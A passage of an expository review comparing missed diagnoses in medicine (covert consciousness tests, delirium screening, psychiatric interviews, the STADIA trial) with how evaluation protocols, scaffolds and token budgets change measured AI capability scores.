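A more troubling problem is that fMRI and EEG hardly agree. In the 2024 study, their agreement was 0.02 to 0.04, barely above the 0 expected by chance. Misses alone do not easily explain this. If half of the patients could follow commands, and each test independently detected 40% of those who could, with no false alarms, agreement would be 0.25. Some of the gap may be sampling error, since only 122 patients had both tests. Alertness can also change between tests, and the two methods may measure different things. Finally, some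 of the positive results may be false.

### How often is a positive result false?

A false alarm looks identical to a covert responder because in both cases the patient does nothing at the bedside and the brain test is positive. Researchers have checked for false alarms by telling healthy volunteers to listen to the commands but not follow them. But volunteers lying still in a laboratory produce cleaner recordings than hospital patients do.

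In *Covert Consciousness*, Young, Nagel and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct check: running the analysis on recordings in which nobody gave a command. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and applied them to routine hospital recordings from 974 patients. They ran each analysis as if commands had been given at the times it normally uses, so every positive result was false.

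Three of the ten analyses gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients, and the other seven for 0% to 6.9%. The researchers then fixed their rules and repeated the exercise on 730 new patients, with similar results. Among patients comatose after cardiac arrest, the same three analyses gave positive results for 12% to 27%, and allowing more than one run per patient raised the rates further.

Each of the three had its own weakness:

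- A spectral test published in 2011, which compares the strength of brain rhythms, treated measurements within one command period as independent when they were not. It called 23% of patients positive, against a stated error rate of 5%.
- A 2026 method for choosing candidates for brain-computer interface training searched many settings and time points and kept the best result. It called 22% positive.
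- A 2018 test based on responses to vibration set its pass mark so low that a patient would reach it by chance about 12% of the time. It called 14% positive.

A corrected calculation fixed the first problem. The spectral test then classified only 0.8% of the new patients as positive, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated imagined movement with rest.

Written descriptions also left room for interpretation. The researchers prepared second versions of two analyses using only the published text. One of these classified 96% of the recordings as positive, while the first version of that analysis had classified 26.5% of the same recordings as positive. Most of the gap came from a single choice that the publication had not stated.

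The 25% figure (60 of 241 patients without visible command-following) depends partly on the EEG tests' false alarm rate. Bodien and colleagues cite four earlier studies for their centres' EEG methods. Gorenshtein and colleagues tested all four methods, and only the 2011 spectral test had a high false alarm rate. Of the 241 patients, 180 had an EEG. Even if none of them could follow commands, a 7% false alarm rate would produce about 13 false positives, too few to explain most of the 60 detections. A 23% rate would produce about 42, but that rate is too high to fit the data, because only 13% of the patients tested with EEG alone were positive. However, 11.5% of comatose patients tested positive on the spectral test, and a similar rate could account for most of the EEG-only positives at any centre that relied on it.

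The 2026 study cannot settle how many of the original patients were false positives, because it lacked those patients' recordings and laboratories may process their data more carefully than a published description suggests. Hearing a command without following it is also different from hearing no command. The study does not apply to fMRI, which was the only test given to 11 of the 60 patients.

Patients' later recovery is some evidence that many positive results are real. McDonough describes a 2019 Columbia University study in which 41% of intensive care patients with covert responses regained functional independence within a year, compared with 10% of those without. The EEG method in that study was among the seven with low false alarm rates (6.9% in the first group of recordings and 3.4% in the second). If its positive results had been mostly noise, they should not have predicted recovery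 so well. However, a less damaged brain might both recover better and produce EEG patterns that an algorithm is more likely to classify as positive. Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that a link with outcome does not validate a test of consciousness.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

If a test misses some true cases and raises some false alarms, the share of patients who test positive is not the share who have the ability. As before, *p* is the proportion of true cases and *f* the false alarm rate. If *s* is the test's sensitivity, or one minus the miss rate, then

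observed rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The observed rate was 25%, and the best available estimate of sensitivity in brain-injured patients is 38%, the rate found among those who obeyed commands or spoke. If there are no false alarms, the proportion of patients who can follow commands among those who appear unable to, *p*, is 25/38, or 66%. If the false alarm rate is 7%, *p* is (25 − 7)/(38 − 7), or 58%. Taken literally, both estimates mean that more than half of these patients can follow commands.

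These estimates should not be taken literally, mainly because the 38% sensitivity comes from patients who can move on command, and the formula applies it to patients who cannot. Covert responders may have fairly intact minds despite being unable to move on command, and so find the task easier than typical minimally conscious patients do. If their sensitivity were 70%, the bottom of the range for healthy volunteers, the estimates would fall to 36% and 29%. Covert responders might equally be more impaired than patients who obey commands, and then the true share would be higher than 66%.

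The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The 12% row uses the spectral test's false alarm rate in comatose patients.

| False alarm rate | No visible command-following, sensitivity 38% | Same patients, sensitivity 70% | Rated unconscious, sensitivity 38% | Same patients, sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 36% | 53% | 29% |
| 7% | 58% | 29% | 42% | 21% |
| 12% | 50% | 22% | 31% | 14% |

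At a false alarm rate of 23%, the first column would fall to 13%. The 38% comes from only 112 patients, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 29% to 47%, which would move the 66% to between 53% and 85%. The formula also assumes one test with one error rate, but six centres used several tests, and a third of the patients had two chances to test positive.

### How many conscious patients are left?

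Brain tests find covert command-following in roughly 15% to 20% of patients whom a bedside examination classifies as unconscious. Some of those results are false positives, but the tests probably miss more patients who can follow commands than they wrongly identify, so the true share is likely higher, though by an unknown amount.

These are shares of negative verdicts. To estimate the scale's miss rate, we can apply them to the Hangzhou study, in which repeated CRS-R examinations found 82 conscious patients and classed 55 as vegetative. If 15% of the 55 were covertly conscious, the scale would have missed 8 of 90 conscious patients (9%), even after five examinations. At 20% it would have missed 11 of 93 (12%), and at the 42% in the table, 23 of 105 (22%). This is only an illustration, because the rates come from patients with a different mix of injuries.

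More careful bedside examinations would find some of these patients. Many people in the 2024 study may have had only one or two CRS-R examinations, and in Hangzhou later examinations found patients whom the first had missed. Hawkins mentions a patient with a positive fMRI who met the criteria for the minimally conscious state after doctors did a more rigorous examination. A positive scan can give staff a reason to look harder for small movements.

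The structured scale still misses conscious patients who cannot produce any visible movement, however often or expertly staff repeat the examination. Stricter scoring rules would not find them either, and looser ones would mostly add false alarms. Only a different kind of test can find these patients, and few hospitals have one. Even among the experts in the 2025 survey, only 28% used tests that ask the patient to perform a mental task.

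Both kinds of test miss some conscious patients. A patient who is aware but can no longer understand speech will fail any task that begins with a spoken instruction, whether the response is a hand movement or a pattern on a scan. *From detection to decision* describes growing interest in passive tests, which record the brain's response to sounds, emotional material or stories without asking the patient to do anything. Until such tests are reliable, nobody can count these patients, and every study above records them as correctly diagnosed.

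## Do structured assessments reduce missed diagnoses elsewhere in medicine?

A single examination with the coma scale caught about two thirds of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but brain injury may be unusual. Researchers have also studied missed diagnoses of delirium and psychiatric disorders, which doctors cannot confirm with a blood test or scan. Structured tests for delirium greatly improve detection when trained people use them, but help less in routine care. In psychiatry, any improvement is hard to measure, and the one large randomised trial found none.

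### Delirium in intensive care

Delirium is a sudden, fluctuating state of confusion common among seriously ill patients. The most studied test for it is the Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit (CAM-ICU), which also works for patients on ventilators who cannot speak. According to the review *Delirium in the ICU*, the examiner checks four features: a sudden onset or fluctuating course, inattention, disorganised thinking and an altered level of consciousness.

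Delirium tools can be checked against an independent diagnosis, because a psychiatrist, neurologist or geriatrician can diagnose delirium from general psychiatric criteria. The coma researchers mostly had to judge the scale against itself. In a study of 126 patients in a 32-bed intensive care unit, such specialists provided the reference diagnosis. When asked whether each patient was delirious, the unit's own doctors recognised 29% of the cases, while trained nurses using a structured tool, the CAM-ICU, recognised 64%. Even if the nurses found every case that the doctors found, they also caught about half of those the doctors missed. But nurses using another structured tool, the Intensive Care Delirium Screening Checklist, recognised only 43%, so the choice of tool matters a good deal.

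*The 2014 updated version of the Confusion Assessment Method* also reports that the CAM-ICU outperformed the opinion of bedside clinicians in 108 patients. When asked, patients who could answer recognised their own delirium in only 38% of cases.

Staff may not know they are missing cases. At a Dutch teaching hospital, intensive care doctors and nurses believed that constant bedside contact made them good at noticing delirium. Over three months, research nurses using the CAM-ICU found delirium on 89 patient-days. The doctors had recognised it on 25 of those days (28%) and the bedside nurses on 31 (35%). Both groups almost never raised a false alarm.

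A common explanation for missed delirium is that many delirious patients are quiet. *EEG spectral biomarkers of postoperative delirium in spinal surgery* notes that withdrawn patients, who make up 47% of cases among elderly surgical patients, seem calm and cooperative. At the Dutch hospital, nurses recognised delirium on 21 of 49 days when the patient was drowsy, but on only 9 of 38 days when the patient was awake and not agitated, so drowsiness was not the main obstacle. Someone who is awake and calm can still be unable to concentrate, and staff may not notice until they set a task that requires concentration.

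### The same tool in routine use

The CAM-ICU, a structured assessment for delirium, detected a larger share of cases in an early study than in later ones. *Delirium in the ICU* cites an early single-centre study in which bedside nurses detected 93% to 100% of cases, and later studies in which the figure was 64% to 81%. A Cochrane review of 25 studies found a pooled figure of 78% (Miranda and Gonzalez, 2023).

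Most such studies rely on people specially trained to use the tool. *Delirium assessment in daily critical care with the CAM-ICU* (Van Eijk, Van den Boogaard and Slooter, 2011) examined the tool's performance in ordinary care. Teams of three delirium experts visited ten intensive care units twice and assessed 282 patients, of whom 101 were comatose and excluded. The experts and the bedside nurses did not know each other's conclusions. The experts diagnosed delirium in 75 patients, and the nurses' routine CAM-ICU had been positive in 35 of them (47%).

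| Who looked for delirium | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without a tool, one unit | 71% | – |
| Trained nurses with the CAM-ICU, same unit | 36% | 12% |
| CAM-ICU, 25 studies pooled | 22% | 5% |
| Bedside nurses with the CAM-ICU, routine care in ten units | 53% | 2% |

If the doctors in those ten units would also have missed 71% of cases without the tool, its routine use caught at least a quarter of those cases, compared with at least half in the study with trained nurses. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and patients differed. In routine care, about 40 of 144 negative results (28%) were wrong.

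A structured tool may even lower the number of cases that staff report. *EEG spectral biomarkers* cites an earlier study in which bedside nurses using the CAM-ICU found delirium in 21% of patients, compared with 37% through unstructured assessment. *Routine use of the Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit*, a before-and-after study in a single unit, also concluded that routine use by bedside nurses may underdiagnose delirium. Some of the diagnoses made without the tool could have been false alarms, so a lower count doesn't prove that more cases were missed. But a nurse may dismiss a suspicion they would otherwise have trusted when the tool gives a negative result.

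*Delirium in the ICU* suggests that differences in how hospitals train staff and introduce the tool may explain why results vary so much. The timing of assessments also matters. *A research algorithm to improve detection of delirium* compared CAM-ICU tests by research nurses, who worked the day shift, with staff's notes in patients' charts. The charts contained no record of delirium for 105 of the 292 cases that the tool identified (36%). Another 28 patients had delirium recorded in their charts but tested negative with the tool. Staff had recorded it during the day for only five of them, and only in the evening or at night for the rest. The study had to count all 28 as chart errors, but some of these patients probably had delirium that came and went while no research nurse was there.

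Many units have the tool but seldom use it. *Delirium Management Quality Improvement Project to Improve Awareness and Screening* reports screening levels as low as 31% in recent studies, although guidelines recommend daily tests. Suppose a unit screens 31% of its patients with a tool that detects 78% of cases, and relies on doctors who detect 29% for the rest. It will detect 0.31 × 78% + 0.69 × 29% = 44% of all cases, so it loses most of the benefit found in the validation studies.

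### Psychiatric interviews

A delirious patient fails a simple attention task in front of the examiner, and specialists broadly agree on what that means. Psychiatric diagnosis depends more on what patients report and how clinicians interpret it. A structured psychiatric interview fixes the questions and the rules for turning answers into a diagnosis. In an ordinary interview, the clinician decides what to ask and may never ask about panic attacks if the patient came in about low mood.

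Structured interviews tend to produce more diagnoses. *Navigating young minds*, a Greek study of K-SADS-PL, a structured interview for children and adolescents, found that every disorder was more common by structured interview than by clinical diagnosis. Some of the additional cases are presumably disorders that clinicians had missed, but others may be false alarms, and there is no way to tell how many without a reference standard. This is why psychiatry has no miss rates as clear as those for delirium.

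Researchers mostly measure agreement instead, using a statistic called kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 comparisons of structured and ordinary interviews for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The average kappa was 0.41, with individual results ranging from 0.12 to 0.66. An older study of 30 young inpatients, listed in *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting*, found a median kappa of 0.50 across six diagnoses.

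Suppose a structured interview and an ordinary interview each give a certain diagnosis to 20 of 100 patients. With a kappa of 0.41, each interview would give the diagnosis to about 9 patients whom the other would not. That is a lot of disagreement, but we can't tell from kappa which interview was right.

Structured interviews can also give different results when the same person is interviewed twice. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 46 studies in which 8,146 people had the same structured interview twice. The average kappa was 0.69. In the example above, about 5 of the 20 people diagnosed at the first interview would lose the diagnosis at the second, and 5 others would gain it. Some of these people's conditions will have changed between interviews, but for the rest one of the two results must be wrong.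 Among mental disorders, kappa was highest for bipolar disorders (0.74) and lowest for psychoses without a mood disorder (0.55). The senior author, Laura Duncan, said the interviews seem to work better for conditions with clearer behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation.

Agreement between different examiners is similar. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, reviewed 93 studies and found average kappas from 0.60 for post-traumatic stress disorder to 0.73 for obsessive–compulsive disorder.

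Asking everyone the same questions can only remove disagreements caused by asking different questions. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries written cases to diagnose from a list of 30 disorders. Doctors given the same case had identical information, yet two of them chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Overall, 66% of the answers matched the diagnosis the researchers had settled on, but this varied from 94% for the bipolar disorder case to between 37% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. Fully trained psychiatrists did not agree with each other significantly more than trainees did.

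These doctors had official diagnostic criteria, and the cases were written to meet them. Much of their disagreement therefore came from interpreting information that had already been collected. Written cases are simpler than real patients in some ways, but harder in others because a doctor cannot ask follow-up questions. Still, the result suggests that a protocol needs to specify how examiners interpret answers as well as what they ask, as the coma scale does.

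### Diagnostic checklists

Checklists are a much lighter kind of structure. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a report of a randomised experiment, explains that doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never considered it or because they settled on another too early, and that a list of possibilities can remind them of alternatives.

The evidence is too thin and mixed to support a general figure for how many missed diagnoses a checklist prevents. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of checklists. Two Canadian studies in cardiology reported better accuracy. A third study, of a symptom checklist, found no difference from usual care. The fourth, in emergency settings, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting further diagnoses, but that doctors needed to use them consistently and together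 with the patient.

### A randomised trial that found no benefit

STADIA, a British trial, provides the best evidence on what happens when an ordinary health service adopts a structured assessment (Sayal, Wyatt and colleagues, 2025, *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a STAndardised DIagnostic Assessment for children*). The trial recruited 1,225 people aged 5 to 17 with emotional difficulties, all newly referred to specialist mental health services in eight parts of England. Half received the usual assessment. The other half, or their parents, were also asked to complete an online questionnaire, the Development and Well-Being Assessment (DAWBA). An algorithm rated the likelihood of each disorder on a four-step scale from "close to average" to "very high". Researchers added the resulting report to the child's clinical record and sent a copy to the family.

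Within a year, clinicians had recorded an emotional disorder in 68 of 610 children in the DAWBA group (11%) and 72 of 609 in the other group (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer diagnoses in the DAWBA group to 3 points more, so the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial gain. The groups also did not differ in symptoms or in the treatment they were offered.

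Many of the referred children probably had an emotional disorder. Of the 494 with a full or partial DAWBA, 332 (67%) scored "very high" for at least one. Even if all 68 recorded diagnoses were for children in this group, the other 264 (80%) had no recorded diagnosis. A "very high" score is a prediction, so some of the 264 may not have had a disorder. But clinicians recorded emotional disorders about as often as surveys find them in the general population, which is implausibly low for children someone had thought ill enough to refer.

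Thomson, Newman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 109 staff, parents and young people for *Barriers and facilitators to using standardised diagnostic assessments*. Few of the clinicians had seen or used a DAWBA report. The reports were hard to find in cumbersome electronic records, and one clinician discovered a report only after the appointment. Some clinicians considered the reports out of date because assessments often took place many months after the referral. Some also ignored a report that conflicted with their own impression.

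Many clinicians also did not want to make a diagnosis. They preferred a "formulation", a description of the child's difficulties without a diagnostic label, because they thought labels were stigmatising or unsuited to children whose symptoms change. Some staff without medical training believed that only doctors should diagnose. The services accepted fewer than half of the original referrals, so many children never reached anyone who could have diagnosed them.

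The trial's strict definition of a diagnosis may have hidden a small effect. If a clinician wrote "anxiety" without the word "disorder", Sayal and colleagues counted the diagnosis as uncertain. When uncertain diagnoses are included, the diagnosis rate is 39% in the DAWBA group and 34% in the other group, a difference that could still be due to chance. Sayal and colleagues think the reports may have led some clinicians to write something vague when they would otherwise have written nothing.

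Earlier, smaller trials in Switzerland and England had been more encouraging. When researchers showed clinicians the DAWBA results, the clinicians' diagnoses moved closer to the tool's. However, agreement with a tool also rises when clinicians copy its mistakes, and each trial took place at a single site.

STADIA also differed from the coma studies, in which the person who applied the scale made the diagnosis, so a newly discovered sign of awareness changed it at once. In STADIA the result went to someone else, often months later, who had to find it, believe it and be willing to write down a diagnosis. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a service can pay for a structured test and still record the same diagnoses as before, but only weak evidence against the accuracy of the DAWBA. A fairer test of the instrument would give the assessing clinician a fresh report at the appointment and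 require a written response to it.

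## How much do standard protocols change the results of AI evaluations?

The STADIA trial compared ordinary clinical practice with and without a structured assessment. No published study seems to have compared AI evaluations with and without a structured protocol. Several written protocols exist, and in some experiments researchers have changed one condition of a test, such as the scaffold or the token budget, and measured how much the score changed. These experiments show how much a test can miss when testers choose that condition badly, but not how often a written protocol would have led them to choose better.

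### What current protocols prescribe

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote a checklist for its own staff. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might raise the score. They report which techniques failed as well as which worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and expects the less formal parts of the checklist to change. Its announcement does not compare results from before and after staff adopted the checklist.

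A tester who fixes every failure ends up doing the task for the model. Guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore distinguish spurious failures from real ones. Testers may fix a spurious failure even during the final test, or count the run as a success. They try to overcome real weaknesses beforehand, on separate practice tasks, and any that remain count against the model.

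In July 2026 a network of nine countries and the European Union published guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and define the ability it should measure.
2. Choose tests that fit the purpose, and avoid any on which all strong models already score near the top.
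3. Split the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Nobody looks at the final set during tuning.
4. Try different prompts and settings, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The settings include how long the model reasons, which company hosts it and whether its safeguards are on.
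5. Run a few tasks to find bugs, then the whole test, with several trials of each task.
6. Keep complete logs, and read the transcripts of failed runs for refusals, misread instructions and formatting errors.

Splitting the tasks guards against overstating a model's ability by tuning prompts on the same tasks used for the reported score. But it leaves fewer tasks for that score, and tests of dangerous capabilities often have few to begin with. AISI has a set of 71 hacking tasks. Keeping a quarter of them for the final result would leave 18, and a score of 50% on 18 tasks has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. It also leaves agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, largely to other guidance, although scaffolds and token budgets matter most in those tests.

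The network's July guidance refers, among other documents, to NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft's practices are voluntary and cover agents as well as language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The July guidance still linked to that first draft.

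The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues covers what developers disclose, not how well they test. To get full credit for elicitation, a developer has to describe the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, any scaffold, and limits on time or tokens. Developers should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions or a reason for not testing any. A company could give its model a tiny token budget and still get full credit by disclosing it, though readers would then know to discount the result.

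European rules are more general on this point. The international network notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). A test with a poor scaffold can be perfectly reproducible, but its external validity would be doubtful if real attackers had a better scaffold. Judging external validity therefore depends heavily on what the company assumes about attackers.

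Companies' safety frameworks give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have reached only 39%. These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they rate written commitments, so a company may test more carefully than its framework promises.

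### Changing the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered its hypotheses and then tested five models on the same questions with three different scaffolds. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The third has the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out. Each model attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

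A software fault complicates the results. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the test software could not read, which ended the attempt. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, calculated both ways:

| Model | Gap if faulty attempts count as wrong | Gap if faulty attempts are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
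| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The often-quoted gap of 28 percentage points is the difference between 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That figure is correct if Opus would have done as well on the faulty attempts as on the others, but the gap falls to 14 points if Opus would have failed all of them. The fault arose when the model tried to fetch a web page, so the affected questions may have been harder than average, and the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

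Some of the gap may also come from differences in tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the web search the other scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. Contrary to the original plan, Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so the gaps could differ for models as people normally use them.

No scaffold was best for every model. Writing a plan first gave Gemini its highest score on the harder questions (86%) but gave Haiku its lowest on the easier ones (23%). A protocol that prescribed any one of the three scaffolds would have led testers to underestimate at least one model. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus, the strongest Claude model tested, depended on it as much as Haiku did. Testers therefore cannot assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve.

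Sometimes a scaffold scores poorly only because it is slow. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with the other. When the researchers multiplied the time limits by 32, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limits had run out of time. Speed matters for some attacks, but an attacker who can leave a model running over a weekend does not face the benchmark's time limits.

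### Changing the token budget

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because models soon got stuck or lost track of what they had done. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found in March 2026 that newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling.

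Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Suppose they solved 60% of all the tasks within 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would then have missed 8 of every 60 solvable tasks, a rough miss rate of 13%. The rate would be about 8% if models solved every task, and higher than 13% if they solved fewer than 60%. This estimate counts a task as solvable only if models solved it within 50 million tokens, although some tasks may need more.

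Large token budgets are not very expensive. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A full evaluation described in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* has five runs on each of 107 tasks at that limit, which at $10 a run would cost a little over $5,000 per model. That is a small sum for a company about to release a model. Time may be a bigger obstacle, since outside testers sometimes have only days before they must report.

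Larger token budgets also improve results on longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. In later tests on the company network, the oldest and newest of five models did level off. The oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest was already completing most of the steps.

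In areas other than hacking, the effect depends heavily on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. On the medical benchmark, which gives partial credit, the best answer's score was used.

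| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
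| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the researchers measured them from the top of a wide range of usual budgets. A tester working at the bottom of that range would miss more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, all six models stopped improving within the small usual budget, so a low limit there misses almost nothing.

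Letting models answer repeatedly inflates some of the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the software told them whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when it did not. A hacker can realistically get such feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but someone planning a biological weapon would seldom get it so quickly. AISI also finds that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. The large effects in hacking tests are therefore a poor guide to how much biological evaluations miss at ordinary budgets.

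Most of this evidence comes from a single institute, but other groups have also found that limits change results. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, reports that success rose substantially when the time limit went from 30 to 60 minutes, and rose less from 60 to 90. It also shows that giving every model the same budget can favour one model over another. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on a small budget because its tokens cost more, but it could achieve the best results with a larger one.

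### How a small budget hides progress

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. AISI found that the number of tokens models need rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work can take billions.

A small token budget also distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that it completes with a given reliability. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

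AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months, so the horizon would grow about fourfold in six months instead of 2.4-fold. An organisation that scheduled its next evaluation using the slower estimate could easily test too late.

The steeper trend appears because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A test with a fixed token budget will therefore miss a growing share of what models can do as they improve. Yet anyone comparing this year's models with last year's would naturally keep the budget the same.

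### When the scaffold hardly matters

A much larger experiment found that most scaffolds made little difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

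These benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. A model can usually answer such questions in a single reply, so a scaffold that supplies tools or organises a long series of steps adds little. The result is consistent with the GAIA experiment, in which models had to find information and work with files, but it shows that "scaffolds matter" is too general a claim to base a protocol on.

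The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on the flattery questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options by accident when it split up a question, which probably explains much of its effect. In a separate comparison, scores on the same questions with and without answer options differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the two versions also needed different scoring methods. On these tests, a protocol that standardised the scaffold but not the question format would have left the more important factor uncontrolled.

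### What published evaluations leave out

Testers can compare or correct for such conditions only if reports state them, and most academic papers do not. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among the papers available in full, only 18% gave the date of testing, and 21% of those that tested models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

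The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so the auditors had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had an index score, the gap was 3.52 points. Careful authors may be more likely both to state the date and to test recent models, so the typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

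Developers and government institutes avoid this lag because they test new models, but incomplete reporting is still a problem for their evaluations because small shortfalls can add up. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine conditions, each of which lets the model show 95% of what it could do. If the losses multiply, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the model's ability, and at 90% each it captures 39%. In practice, a good choice of one condition can make up for a poor choice of another, so the example is more a warning than an estimate. But it shows how a team could get a result that is far too low without making any serious mistake.

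### The same conditions or the same effort?

Many evaluators fix a budget on purpose. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a recent hacking benchmark, allows 150 steps for attacks on websites, 500 for attacks that spread through an internal network, and two hours for any task. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for cybersecurity, argues that budgets should be fixed because success rises with computing power, so a score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model. It also argues that one model's best result from many attempts should not appear on the same chart as another's result from a single attempt. Both points are sound when the goal is to find out which of two models is better.

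A dangerous capability evaluation is meant to find the limit of what a model can do, not to compare models. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding this limit requires best-case performance, with enough resources to get past incidental failures. A low fixed budget makes that harder, and if every tester adopts it, they will all miss the same tasks that the model could do, just as clinicians who rely on the Glasgow Coma Scale all miss the same eye movements.

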